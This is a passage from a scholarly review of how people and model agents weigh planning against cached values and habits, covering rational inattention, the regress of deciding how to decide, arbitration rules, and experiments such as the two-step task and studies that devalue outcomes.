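where $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes the action overall and $\beta$ plays the part of $1/\lambda$. Frequent actions get a bonus in every state, so the agent tends to repeat them even where they are not the best. In an earlier paper on this tendency, Gershman analyzed two sets of human data and found that people came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and the complexity of their policies.

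Ted Moskovitz and colleagues also penalize the complexity of the default itself, using the principle of minimum description length, which favors whatever takes the least information to write down. They train one neural network to be a simple default policy and another to depart from it where that is worthwhile. The default then learns only regularities that hold across many situations, which helps to explain what becomes habitual. In rational inattention, by contrast, the default can be an arbitrarily complicated function of past actions.

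The value $Q(s,a)$ in the formula could come from a cache or from planning. An agent could therefore plan perfectly and still favor its usual action, or rely entirely on cached values and have no default action.

### How far the comparison with caching holds

The devaluation test can often distinguish a default probability, which records how often an agent takes an action, from a cached value, which records how good the action is. Suppose the agent with the key has a default probability of 0.9 of fetching it, and information has a price of 1. If a change makes the long way round better by 2, the agent will still fetch the key 55% of the time. This falls to 14% if the long way is better by 4, and to 0.3% if the key becomes worthless, which makes the long way better by 8. An agent using a cached value would fetch the key equally often in all three cases until it had relearned the value.

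The test fails if the default probability is 1, because the agent then ignores the change, however large, and behaves exactly like one with an outdated cache. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to make checking easier, or announce in advance that more is at stake, and see whether the agent begins to check.

Information is also a poor measure of computation. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, gives the example of a drug company's chief executive who could order a clinical trial, commission a focus group on two packages, or step outside to see if it is raining. If yes and no are equally likely in each case, each answer provides one bit of information, but the answers take vastly different amounts of effort to get. The same is true in planning. Whether a chess move wins is a yes-or-no question, but answering it may take one step of search or thirty. Ilut and Valchev also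 measure thought by the reduction in entropy, and allow for harder problems by raising $\kappa$. But $\kappa$ then has to be set using some other measure, such as the number of search steps.

Steiner and colleagues link attention to time in one version of their model, where an agent can take in a limited amount of information per period and loses something by waiting. Agents with intermediate capacity take the longest to decide. Those with very little capacity decide sooner because they would gain too little by waiting, and those with a lot decide sooner because they quickly learn enough. This differs from the usual expectation that less capable agents take longer.

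People may stick with an action because switching really is costly, because they have come to like it, or merely because they have done it often, which is how some psychologists define habit. Steiner and colleagues show that in any single, unchanging task, a virtual switching cost from inattention fits the choices exactly as well as a real one. The two can be distinguished by making the world change more often. A real switching cost, such as a fee for breaking a contract, stays the same, while the virtual cost falls as the agent learns that its last choice is a poorer guide to the next.

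## Deciding how to decide without an infinite regress

Before an agent weighs the benefit of planning against the time it takes, it could ask whether the weighing is worth doing, then whether asking that is worth doing, and so on. In the key example, planning takes 1 second. If deciding whether to plan also takes 1 second, as does each further decision about whether to decide, the agent never sets off.

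An infinite series of decisions can take a finite amount of time. If the first takes 1 second and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they take 2 seconds altogether. Philippe Mongin makes a similar point in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000), and argues that a regress is harmless if the answers settle, meaning that from some level on, every further level leads to the same choice.

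### The regress in economics

Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), calls the original problem of finding the best action $P$. If thinking takes effort, the agent also faces the problem of how much effort $T$ to spend on $P$, which Conlisk calls $F(P)$:

$$\max_T\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pi(X(T))\bigr] - CT$$

Here $X(T)$ is the action the agent reaches after effort $T$, $\Pi$ is the payoff, and $C$ is the cost of a unit of effort. With no effort the agent follows a rule of thumb, and more effort tends to bring it closer to the best action. But solving $F(P)$ also takes effort, which the formula leaves out. Including that effort gives a third problem, $F(F(P))$, which leaves out the effort of solving $F(F(P))$.

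Conlisk asks why an agent that cannot solve $P$ should be able to solve $F(P)$, which is often more complicated. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) raises the same objection to metareasoning in general. Conlisk advises economists to study $P$ and $F(P)$ and, at least at first, ignore the rest of the regress. Later models, some of which *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) reviews, also let agents decide whether to continue reasoning by comparing the expected improvement with the effort that more reasoning would take.

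Mongin gives a simple case in which the answers never settle. Suppose a rule takes more effort to follow when it can lead to more actions. The rule "fetch the key if the locks are old, otherwise take the long way" can lead to two actions. On a day with old locks, "always fetch the key" leads to the same action with less effort, and on a day with new locks, so does "always take the long way". An agent that counts effort should therefore switch to whichever simple rule suits the day. But choosing between the simple rules according to the locks is itself a rule with two possible results, so the agent should replace it at the next level for the same reason. Mongin proves that this continues forever unless the original rule always gives the same action. The proof assumes that the same fact, here the state of the locks, affects every level, and Mongin accepts that the regress could behave quite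 differently without this assumption.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, reaches a more hopeful result. In his example, an agent can take \$100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and \$200 otherwise. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime. It could try to compute the answer or look for a book of algorithms, but it may not know how hard the computation would be or whether the book would help. Each option for reducing the uncertainty is itself uncertain, and the agent could look for ways to reduce that uncertainty too.

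Lipman proves that if a theorist keeps adding options and uncertainties in this way, the process eventually reaches a fixed point, where the set of options already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about that set. The finite levels are usually not enough, even though there are infinitely many of them, because a single procedure can use computations from every finite level and so belong to none of them. The theorist then has to add levels beyond all the finite ones. The finite levels are enough if each procedure has a limited number of steps and each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels of uncertainty.

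Lipman's proof shows that it is consistent to describe an agent with limited rationality as choosing the option that looks best to it, including options about how to think. But the proof does not show how to construct the set of options, and it takes the agent's view of them as given. Lipman stresses that this view may be badly wrong. An agent that fetches a useless key every day because it wrongly believes planning is pointless still fits his result. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that the higher levels of the regress have little to do with the problems real agents face, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the last and soon adds little benefit.

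### Ways to stop

One response to the regress is to stop at some level and accept an imperfect decision there, as *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) proposes. When time runs out, its agent acts on the best argument it has found. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested settling for an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that the agent still has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to examine its options, and it could deliberate about both.

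Another reply is that the agent doesn't have to choose its top-level rule, because a designer, evolution or earlier learning can supply it. This is a form of amortization. For example, a month of design work can serve every decision a robot makes.

We can then judge the whole program by its results, as Russell and Subramanian recommend. They compare this to the shift in moral philosophy from judging individual acts to judging general rules. By that standard, always fetching the key was the better program when the locks rarely changed, even though it sometimes led to a wasted trip. Thorstad would assess the trip separately, as a mistake, while allowing that following the program that led to it may still have been rational.

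*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) shows how a rule worked out in advance can stop the regress. It divides an agent's time into three parts: $t_e$ for solving the problem, $t_m$ for working out how to solve it efficiently, and a small constant $t_{mm}$ for deciding how to divide time between the other two. $t_{mm}$ can be constant because the designer has already derived a formula for the best division, so the agent only has to put in a few numbers.

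Their simplest model has no $t_m$, and the agent only decides when to stop. After $t_e$ seconds, the answer is worth $1 - e^{-kt_e}$, where $k$ is the speed of progress, and each second of delay subtracts $c$ from that value. The agent should stop after $\ln(k/c)/k$ seconds, which is 9.16 seconds if $k$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.04. Doubling $c$ reduces this to 2.23 seconds.

Now suppose the agent needs an answer worth 0.9, and each second of metareasoning raises $k$ by an amount $l$. The total time is

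$$t_m + \frac{2.3}{0.1 + l\,t_m} + t_{mm},$$

where 2.3 is $-\ln(1-0.9)$. Without metareasoning, the answer takes 23 seconds. If $l$ is 0.1, the best division is 3.8 seconds of metareasoning and 4.8 of problem solving, or 8.6 seconds in total. If $l$ is below about 0.004, the agent should start on the problem at once.

The formula takes almost no time to use, but the agent needs estimates of $k$ and $l$. If it gets them from past problems, it is relying on cached values to decide how to think. Like any cached values, these estimates can be out of date, and an agent that only plugs them into the formula will not notice.

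### The blind spot in arbitration

Keramati and colleagues' rule also stops the regress with cached estimates. The agent calculates the benefit of planning entirely from its cached distributions, so information available only through planning cannot affect whether it plans.

Suppose the rooms become worthless, so fetching the key is now worth 0. Its cached value is still 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and the long way round is worth 8. The agent estimates the benefit of planning at 0.0085, well below the 0.3 needed to justify planning, so it fetches the key without planning, even though planning would have improved its choice by 8.

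The agent has applied its rule correctly. Its cached distribution gives about a 2% chance that the key is worth less than 8, and practically no chance that it is worth 0. The error is in that distribution, which is also the agent's only evidence about whether it needs checking.

In Keramati and colleagues' model, telling the agent about the rooms does not help, because instructions can change what the planner knows but do not affect arbitration. The researchers acknowledge this as a limitation, since people can sometimes override a habit when told that the situation has changed. In this model the agent never makes a plan, whereas under the variance rule it completes one before ignoring it.

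If everything else stayed the same, the agent would plan again only after one of these changes:

| Quantity | Now | Needed before the agent plans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the key's cached value | 1 | above about 2.5 |
| Gap between the two cached values | 2 | below about 0.22 |
| Average reward per second | 0.3 | below about 0.0085 |

The average reward falls slowly. If it moves 2% of the way towards each new reward, as in Keramati and colleagues' simulations, it needs 177 updates without reward to fall far enough. If an agent keeps earning rewards elsewhere, its average may never fall that far. The simulated rats recovered partly because the test gave them no rewards, so their recovery may be a poor guide to how such an agent would behave.

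The gap between the cached values can close sooner, but only through wasted trips. Suppose the agent moves its cached values a tenth of the way towards each new estimate, and its uncertainty stays the same. The first trip lowers the value of using the key but not the value of fetching it, as in the example of the changed locks. After eight trips, the value of fetching the key is 8.13 and the estimated benefit of planning is 0.34, so the agent plans. By then it has lost 64 units because it did not use 0.3 units on planning earlier.

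If the agent instead moves its cached value halfway to each new estimate, the value of fetching the key falls to 7.5 after two trips. The estimated benefit of planning is then 0.20, so the agent still doesn't plan, but it takes the long way because that route now has the higher cached value. A change in behavior after a few bad outcomes is therefore not evidence that the agent has started planning.

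### Learning how much to plan

People seem to learn from experience how much planning is worthwhile. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, had 208 people guide a spider through a maze 35 times. As in Consul and colleagues' task, people could pay a fee to reveal what each place held, here by clicking on it. The researchers varied the fee and the size of the possible gains and losses:

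| Possible gains and losses | Fee per click | Average clicks per trial | Change over the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 to 100 | 5 | 5.58 | increase |
| −1,000 to 100 | 1 | 5.69 | increase |
| −6 to 6 | 5 | 0.64 | decrease |
| −6 to 6 | 1 | 2.59 | decrease |

People learned to click more where a wrong turn could be disastrous and less where little was at stake. The fee made a clear difference only when the stakes were low. When they were high, it was tiny compared with the possible loss. The researchers left out 15 people who never clicked, which could slightly inflate the averages in the low-stakes conditions, where never clicking may have been sensible. Leaving them out would not explain why the remaining people changed over time.

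He and colleagues then compared models of how people learn this. Their results suggest that people directly adjust their tendency to plan, without first estimating the value of each computation. In the model they favor, an internal reward for useful information speeds up learning. After each click, this reward equals how much better the new best path is than the old one. For example, if a click reveals that the planned route loses 50 points and another route is expected to gain 10, the internal reward is 60.

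A learned tendency like this stops the regress because using it requires no further deliberation. It can also work well. In one task, an agent had to decide when to stop thinking and make a prediction. The rule that Callaway and colleagues' program learned did at most 5.19% worse than the best possible rule. But the program was tested on the same kind of problem it was trained on. In a new setting, a learned tendency to plan can be wrong, just as a cached value can.

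In 2018, Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues proposed that people learn to predict the value of mental effort from features of a situation. If so, people should sometimes make an effort in a new situation just because it shares features with one where effort was rewarded. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues tested this in 2021 with color words printed in colored ink. People could either name the ink color, which takes effort, or read the word, which is nearly automatic. They learned which colors and which words signaled a reward for each task. The researchers then combined these colors and words so that past experience favored naming the color, but reading the word now earned the reward. As predicted, people still named the color too often. The experiment tested effortful attention rather than planning, but a learned tendency to plan could carry over to new situations in the same way.

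The number of methods also affects how hard it is to choose between them. In 2017, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths found that the best number of decision systems for an agent depends on how much the environment varies and how much computation it takes to choose between the systems. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate, much like caching and planning.

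Having fewer methods to choose from can be better. Suppose the agent with the key could add a third method that plans only one step. This would save 0.25 units on a third of its trips, or 0.083 per trip on average. If considering a third method takes time worth 0.1 units on every trip, the agent is better off without it. If the method helped on half of the trips, it would save 0.125 per trip on average and be worth having.

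### Noticing when the cache is wrong

Any rule for overriding the cache can err by letting a wrong cached value through or by starting to plan when the cached value was fine. Thorstad points out that the only way to avoid letting wrong values through completely is to override every time, which gives up the benefit of fast decisions.

The example of the key illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose the key becomes worthless about once in 200 trips, and the agent is the slow learner that needs eight wasted trips before it plans. Suppose also that the agent corrects its cached value when planning reveals a change. Otherwise it would fetch the key again the next time it didn't plan.

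| When the agent plans | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|
| Only when Keramati and colleagues' rule calls for it | 0.32 |
| On every trip | 0.30 |
| On a random third of trips | 0.18 |
| After a surprising result | 0.04 |
| After a surprising result, with a false alarm on one trip in ten | 0.07 |

Random checks cut the loss by almost half, and they can detect even changes that produce no surprise, such as an improvement in the route the agent never takes. Detecting that improvement requires planning both routes, which takes twice as long. But checking uses 0.1 units per trip and almost always finds that nothing has changed. For the fast learner, which wastes only two trips after each change, random checks at this rate would raise the average loss from 0.08 to 0.14.

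An agent that plans only after a surprise spends no extra time while everything goes as expected. But it must get at least one bad result before it plans, and it has to connect that result with the right decision. Since the error first occurs at the end of the trip, the agent needs to treat a surprise anywhere along the route as a reason to plan the next trip from the start. A gradual change may never produce a surprise large enough to trigger planning.

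People seem to have a signal of this kind, though they don't always act on it. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Yet people take longer on problems like this, and feel less sure, than on versions where the obvious answer is right. They may notice a risk of error but judge it too small to justify working the problem out.

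If one mistake could be disastrous, waiting for a surprise before planning is too risky, so the agent can plan whenever the stakes are high. Suppose one trip in twenty has stakes ten times as large, so that fetching a useless key on that trip loses 80 units. An agent that plans only after a surprise risks this loss on the first trip after each change. That trip has a one in twenty chance of being high-stakes, so the average loss is 4 units per change, or 0.02 per trip. Planning before every high-stakes trip uses an average of 0.015 units per trip, which makes it just worthwhile, though it would not be worthwhile if changes were half as frequent.

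The agent also has to recognize high stakes without relying on the cached values it is trying to check. In the blind-spot example, according to those values, choosing the key over the long way gains 2 units, when it actually loses 8. A useful trigger for planning has to depend on something else, such as a warning or the fact that the agent cannot undo the action.

To handle changes it already knows about, the agent could record which facts each cached value depends on. When it learned that the rooms were empty, it would mark the key's value as doubtful and plan before its next trip. This would avoid even the first wasted trip, but the agent would need memory for the record and time to search it whenever it learned something new.

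## Testing whether people and animals act on cached values

Every theory of arbitration predicts when an agent will rely on cached values, so testing a theory requires a way to tell caching from planning. The devaluation test measures the effect of only one change, but fitting a model of how someone decides takes many choices under changing conditions. Researchers therefore often use a task in which the worth of each option changes slowly throughout.

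### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 people make two choices on each of 201 trials. They first chose between two symbols, which we can call left and right. Left led to a blue pair of options 70% of the time and a green pair 30% of the time, and right did the reverse. They then chose an option from the pair they reached. Each option paid money with a probability that drifted over the session.

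Suppose a learner values every option at 0.5 and moves its estimates a fifth of the way towards each new result. It chooses left, lands in green by a rare transition, and wins a reward of 1, so its value for the green option rises to 0.6. A learner that caches values also raises its value for left to 0.6, because a reward followed that choice, and it chooses left again. A planner instead values left at $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$ and right at 0.57, so it switches to right, which leads to green more often.

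| Last trial | Cached values | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

People showed both patterns. They repeated their first choice more often after a reward, and the effect of the reward depended on the transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that takes a weighted average of the cached and planned values, and the median weight on planning was 0.39. In the example, an agent with this weight prefers left to right by about 0.05 after a reward that followed a rare transition and by 0.08 after one that followed a common transition. It tends to repeat its choice in both cases, but more reliably after the common transition.

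The researchers also scanned people's brains. Activity in the ventral striatum reflected both planned values and the prediction errors from which a cache learns, although the researchers had expected only the prediction errors. It reflected planned values more in people whose choices relied more on planning. Activity there is therefore not specific to caching.

### Caching that looks like planning

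Planning has little or no advantage over caching in this task. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both kinds of agent with their settings tuned to earn as much as possible. The planner won on 55.7% of trials, the caching agent on 55.8%, and an agent choosing at random on 50%. An arbitration rule that weighs the benefit of planning against the computation it requires would therefore select caching here. People who plan anyway may do so because the experimenters explained the task to them.

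Researchers can make planning worthwhile by making the task more predictable. Akam and colleagues tried a version with no second choice, in which the common transitions occurred 80% of the time. The reward probabilities were 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in the other, and they swapped occasionally. The planner now earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the caching agent on 59.4%. But in this version the caching agent also showed the planner's pattern, even though it ignored transitions when it learned.

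The false sign of planning appears because some outcomes are more likely after a good choice. A reward after a common transition is four times as likely if the agent chose the better action ($0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, against $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$). A reward after a rare transition is four times as likely if it chose the worse one. An agent that has just chosen the better action usually already preferred it strongly, so it tends to choose it again. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct removed the false sign. In the original task the distortion was tiny, and Akam and colleagues do not think it undermines the earlier results with people.

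Other imitations are harder to detect. An agent can learn by trial and error to treat the last result as a cue, with rules such as "after a reward in blue, choose left" and "after a reward in green, choose right". Its choices then follow the planner's pattern, although it never simulates consequences. Researchers can distinguish it from a planner by testing the effect of earlier trials, because only the last trial affects this agent's choice, whereas a planner's estimates also reflect earlier ones.

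A strategy that imitates planning better keeps track of which place currently gives more reward and takes a fixed action in each case. It got about as much reward as the planner, and earlier trials affected its choices in much the same way, even from several trials back. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a model of each to the choices. They suggest that heavily trained animals have both the experience and the incentive to learn such strategies.

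One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that left starts leading mostly to green. Fixed rules then stop working, but a planner can update its model and keep planning. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes such a task.

### Planning that looks like caching

Researchers can also mistake planning for caching. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much apparent caching comes from people who plan with a wrong idea of how the task works. When people received more detailed instructions, their choices showed little or no sign of simple cached values.

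The numbers appear in an earlier poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018). In total, 45 people did the task with a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions. The median weight on planning was 0.76 in one version and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people. These figures come from separate experiments, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

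One simulated agent always planned, but wrongly believed that choosing a certain first symbol was unlucky and would halve the value of whatever came next. The standard analysis misclassified its behavior as a mixture of planning and caching.

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, tested what people do when the task isn't explained to them. They gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task in sessions of 300 trials. In the first session, people repeated choices that had led to a reward, whatever the transition. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed clear use of planning. After the researchers explained the task, planning increased strongly.

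This is partly a reply to Hare and Feher da Silva. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues fitted three kinds of planner with mistaken beliefs, and all three explained the choices of uninstructed people worse than the standard models did. People who had not been told how the task worked could have held some other mistaken belief, but simple learning from reward explains their choices with fewer assumptions.

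Even in the first session, the volunteers made the second key press in about 0.40 seconds after a common transition and 0.51 seconds after a rare one, so they had come to expect the common one, even though they weren't using that knowledge to choose. An experimenter therefore can't assume that people who can predict what follows an action use that prediction to plan.

How much people plan in the two-step task thus depends heavily on what they have been told, so a single score is a poor measure of how much someone plans in general. Practice also does little to produce habits in the task. In Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, practice led some people to plan more, and *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports little effect of training in either direction.

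### Training habits in people

Extensive training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation, but this has been much harder to show in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments in which more training did not produce stronger habits. In the first, 74 students pressed a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the wrist on the same side. One group had two training trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and watched whether they kept pressing the pedal for that side. The other experiments used a loud noise in place of the shock, a task with rewards that lost their value, and two repeats of the only earlier success, in which people had pressed keys for snacks for either one day or three.

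The failures affect how to interpret earlier studies of compulsive patients, who often keep responding for an outcome that has lost its value. If these tests don't detect habits from long training, the patients may keep responding because their planning is impaired. That would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder had more uncertain planning.

A later experiment had more success by moving the training out of the laboratory. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave 133 people a phone game they could open whenever they liked to look for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit took about ten seconds and used up a little gold. Some people received a message on the third day, and others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full. Further visits that day could only lose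 them gold.

The researchers estimated, by fitting a statistical model, that visits fell by 88% after short training and by 77% and 72% in two groups with longer training. So longer training left people less sensitive to devaluation, although most of their visits still stopped. The evidence has weak points. The statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance did not suit the data, so they had to choose another. A score for each person's sensitivity to devaluation showed no difference between short and long training. People with higher model-free scores in the two-step task were also more sensitive to devaluation in the game, the opposite of what we would expect if both tests measured the same kind of habit.

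*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes another success, in which people became inflexible within a session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude roughly half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in the next. They have not yet tested whether the results relate to habits in daily life.

Some behaviour may look habitual only because the devaluation was too weak. Someone who has eaten their fill of chocolate may still want a little more. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) used a stronger devaluation in *Motivational control of habits*. Their 41 participants learned which symbols went with which fictional currencies and, separately, which button earned each currency. Seeing a symbol then made them press the matching button more. Researchers have treated this effect as habitual because it sometimes survives devaluation, but here it disappeared once the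 experimenters declared the currency worthless.

### Habits without cached values

An agent that keeps working for a devalued reward may not be acting on a cached value. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that people form habits by repeating actions, whether or not the actions lead to reward. This is close to the older view in psychology. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) explain in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* that psychologists usually define a habit as a link between a cue and a response, whereas in the model-free account the agent compares stored values. Researchers who study cue-response habits tend to use tasks with stable rewards, while those who study cached values mostly use the two-step task.

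Participants in Daw and colleagues' study tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward, but this tendency alone cannot explain why they repeated it more often after a win.

Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, looked for an effect of repetition in 70 people. On each of 320 trials, people had six seconds to make four moves across a grid, collecting points to match a target as closely as they could. The screen highlighted one sequence of moves that was often, but not always, a good choice. In the researchers' model, the probability of choosing sequence $i$ is

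$$P(i) \propto R_i^{\,\beta}\,(n_0 + n_i),$$

where $R_i$ is its expected reward, $n_i$ is how many times the person has used it, and $\beta$ sets the influence of reward. A small starting count $n_0$ makes past use matter more.

The same rule can describe the agent with the key. Suppose fetching the key is now worth 4 and the long way round is worth 8, but the agent has fetched the key 30 times and gone the long way 5 times. With $\beta = 1$ and $n_0 = 1$, it fetches the key 72% of the time. With $n_0 = 100$, it does so only 38% of the time. In both cases the agent knows what each route is currently worth, so outdated values don't explain why it sometimes picks the worse one.

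Simple counts gave only weak evidence of such a bias. People used the highlighted sequence on 53.3% of trials in the first half and 55.2% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. They also used fewer different sequences over time, but the people who narrowed their choices most tended to improve most, so they may just have been learning which sequences worked well. But the model with repetition predicted the group's choices better than three models without it. When the models were compared for each person separately, it was the best model for 27 of the 70 people, and the other 43 showed little bias.

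Legler and colleagues' results are evidence that repetition influences some people's choices in addition to reward-seeking. But they didn't include a standard learner of cached values among the models they compared, so their results don't show that repetition explains habits better than caching does.

### Caching solutions that planning found

In *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, Zhu, Syan and colleagues (2026) studied how control changes as people learn to reach around obstacles. People moved a robotic handle through a maze to a target, and the robot pushed back when they hit a block. Eighteen people could see the blocks and another 18 had to find them by touch. Each person did 25 mazes, with ten trials per maze from different starting points.

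In both groups, the fitted weight on cached values rose over the ten trials, even when people could see the whole maze from the start. These people's model of the maze was about as good on the first trial as on the last, so growing doubt about the model can't explain the change. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise to the effort of planning. The weight was also higher in places a person had visited more often and in places further from the target, where a plan would need more steps.

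In simulations, an agent with only cached values seldom reached the target and did barely better than one moving at random. Agents that combined cached values with planning did well. Planning found the early routes, and the cached values then let the agent repeat them. Without planning, the agent would have had little worth caching, so the two methods were not independent competitors.

People who relied more on cached values also moved faster, even when the researchers counted only movements that touched no block. These people took somewhat longer routes when the maze was visible, as expected if they gave up some accuracy to avoid planning. These are correlations between people, and someone could be quick and repetitive for other reasons.

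The experiment can't separate the effects of cached values from those of repetition alone. Zhu and colleagues chose not to test a model in which habits come from how often a person has made each movement, because they expected its predictions to be too similar to those of the cached-value model. Their cached values began at zero and rose along routes that reached the target, which were also the routes people repeated. The target's value also stayed the same throughout each maze, so nothing forced the two models' predictions to differ.

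### Designing a more convincing test

A better test would change what an outcome is worth after training, and check that people know about the change. It would also break the usual link between how often someone performs an action and how well it pays. Experimenters could have people perform two actions equally often, one for a large reward and one for a small reward, and then make both rewards worthless. The explanations would predict:

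| | Planning | Cached values | Pure repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the change | both actions stop | both continue, the better-paid one more | both continue equally |
| After repeated disappointing results | both remain stopped | both decline | both continue |
| Effect of adding steps between action and reward | slower choices | little effect on speed | little effect on speed |

In the first phase, the person does not receive the outcomes, as in the original devaluation test, and in the second phase they do. Each disappointing outcome then lowers a cached value, whereas a habit based on repetition grows stronger every time the person acts.

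The last row requires a measure of time or effort, because people could also stop at once without planning if they had a predictive map or had updated a cached value while reading the instructions. A fast response doesn't show that someone used a cached value either, since repeating a past action is just as fast. Experimenters can measure effort more directly with a task like the one Consul and colleagues used, in which people pay to reveal hidden rewards.

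Few people will fit one column exactly, so the researchers would also have to compare models of each person's choices and response times. These models should include planning, cached values, pure repetition, mixtures of the three, and planners who misunderstand the task in plausible ways. Before collecting data, the researchers should simulate each of these agents and check that their analysis identifies it correctly. In the simplified two-step task, this check would have shown that an agent with only cached values could be mistaken for a planner.

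## Effects of mental load, time pressure, stress and stakes

Theories of arbitration also predict how people respond when planning becomes harder or more worthwhile. Researchers have tested these predictions by giving people a second task, hurrying them, putting them under stress or raising the rewards for choosing well.

Accounts based on uncertainty, time and effort often predict the same response. Early in training, planning is worth 0.79 to the agent with the key and uses time worth 0.3. If a distraction makes planning three times slower, the time is worth 0.9, so the agent uses its cached value. If the distraction instead makes planning less accurate, raising the search noise from 0.5 to 2 per step, the variance rule switches the agent to the cache after about 13 trips instead of 30. If planning becomes a strain that the agent values at another 0.5, the time and strain total 0.8, which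 exceeds the benefit, so the agent again uses its cached value.

People who seem to plan less may be using cached values more, or they may instead be making more mistakes when they plan, looking fewer steps ahead, or repeating a familiar action without consulting any value.

### Doing a second task

In *The Curse of Planning* (Otto, Gershman and colleagues, 2013), people doing the two-step task relied more on model-free learning when they also had to do a demanding second task. The balance between model-free learning and planning shifted from trial to trial as the demands changed, and people's response times reflected how much computation their current strategy took.

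Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, found the same effect in 22 people who were new to the two-step task. On trials with a second task, two numbers appeared above the first pair of options, and people had to remember which was larger in value and which was larger in print. The fitted weight on planning was 0.12 lower on these trials. Another 23 people practiced the two-step task alone for two days, and adding the second task on the third day had no detectable effect on their weight on planning. In the first group, which did the second task every day, the weight on planning under load rose by 0.32 from the first day to the third.

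Practice therefore protected planning from distraction, although one might have expected it to replace planning with habit. Economides and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. With practice, the brain may do the same calculations more efficiently, or other parts of the task, such as recognizing the pictures, may need less attention. People may also have learned to work out new values at the end of each trial and store them for the next choice. In that case, they chose using cached values that planning had produced.

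The weight measures only planning's share of the total influence on choice, so the lower weight in beginners doesn't show that they used cached values more. Suppose planned values have an influence of 4 and cached values an influence of 2, so the weight on planning is 4/6, or 0.67. If a distraction halves the influence of planned values and doesn't change that of cached values, the weight falls to 2/4, or 0.5. Choices also become more random, because the total influence has fallen from 6 to 4.

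Load seems to make choices more random and weaken planning, more than it shifts people to cached values. Under load, both groups in Economides and colleagues' study chose more randomly and gave less weight to the latest rewards. A second analysis confirmed that beginners planned less under load, but found no increase in the influence of cached values. *The neurocognitive role of working memory load* reports a similar pattern in 56 people who learned when to press a button while also doing a memory task. Load slowed their learning and made their choices more random, but it did not strengthen their Pavlovian bias, an automatic tendency to act when a reward is at stake and hold back when a loss is.

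These experiments don't separate the effects of uncertainty, time and effort. Varying how much people could earn with the time they save could separate them. If load works by slowing planning, it should reduce planning more when time is worth more, but if it adds a fixed effort, its effect should not depend on the value of time.

### Answering in a hurry

Hardwick and colleagues (2019) showed that time pressure can reveal a habit that otherwise stays hidden. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. People learned which of four keys to press for each of four signals. One group practiced for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. Everyone then learned a revised version in which two of the signals had swapped keys. When people had to answer quickly,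 the highly trained group pressed the old keys more often than the other group, but the groups did not differ when people had more than 600 milliseconds.

Hardwick and colleagues suggest that the habit is active all along and that a slower, deliberate response normally replaces it. If so, people need not decide whether to plan. If the old response is ready after 300 milliseconds and the new one after 500, a person who must answer at 400 will give the old one, however useful planning would have been. The result therefore supports the assumption that deliberation takes time, which is missing from the original variance rule. It does not support any particular way of weighing that time against the benefits of deliberation. People could also have pressed the old key either because of its cached value or because they had pressed it so often before.

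To study repetition more closely, Frölich and colleagues gave 100 people 600 milliseconds to press the key matching each target on a screen. In some blocks, the targets followed a repeating 12-step sequence, which people learned mostly without being told about it. Occasionally two targets appeared, and people could choose either. Two of the four screen positions paid out 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and people knew which were better.

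In Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, 60 people did a revised version. The simplest model with a habit gives the probability of choosing the better-paid key as

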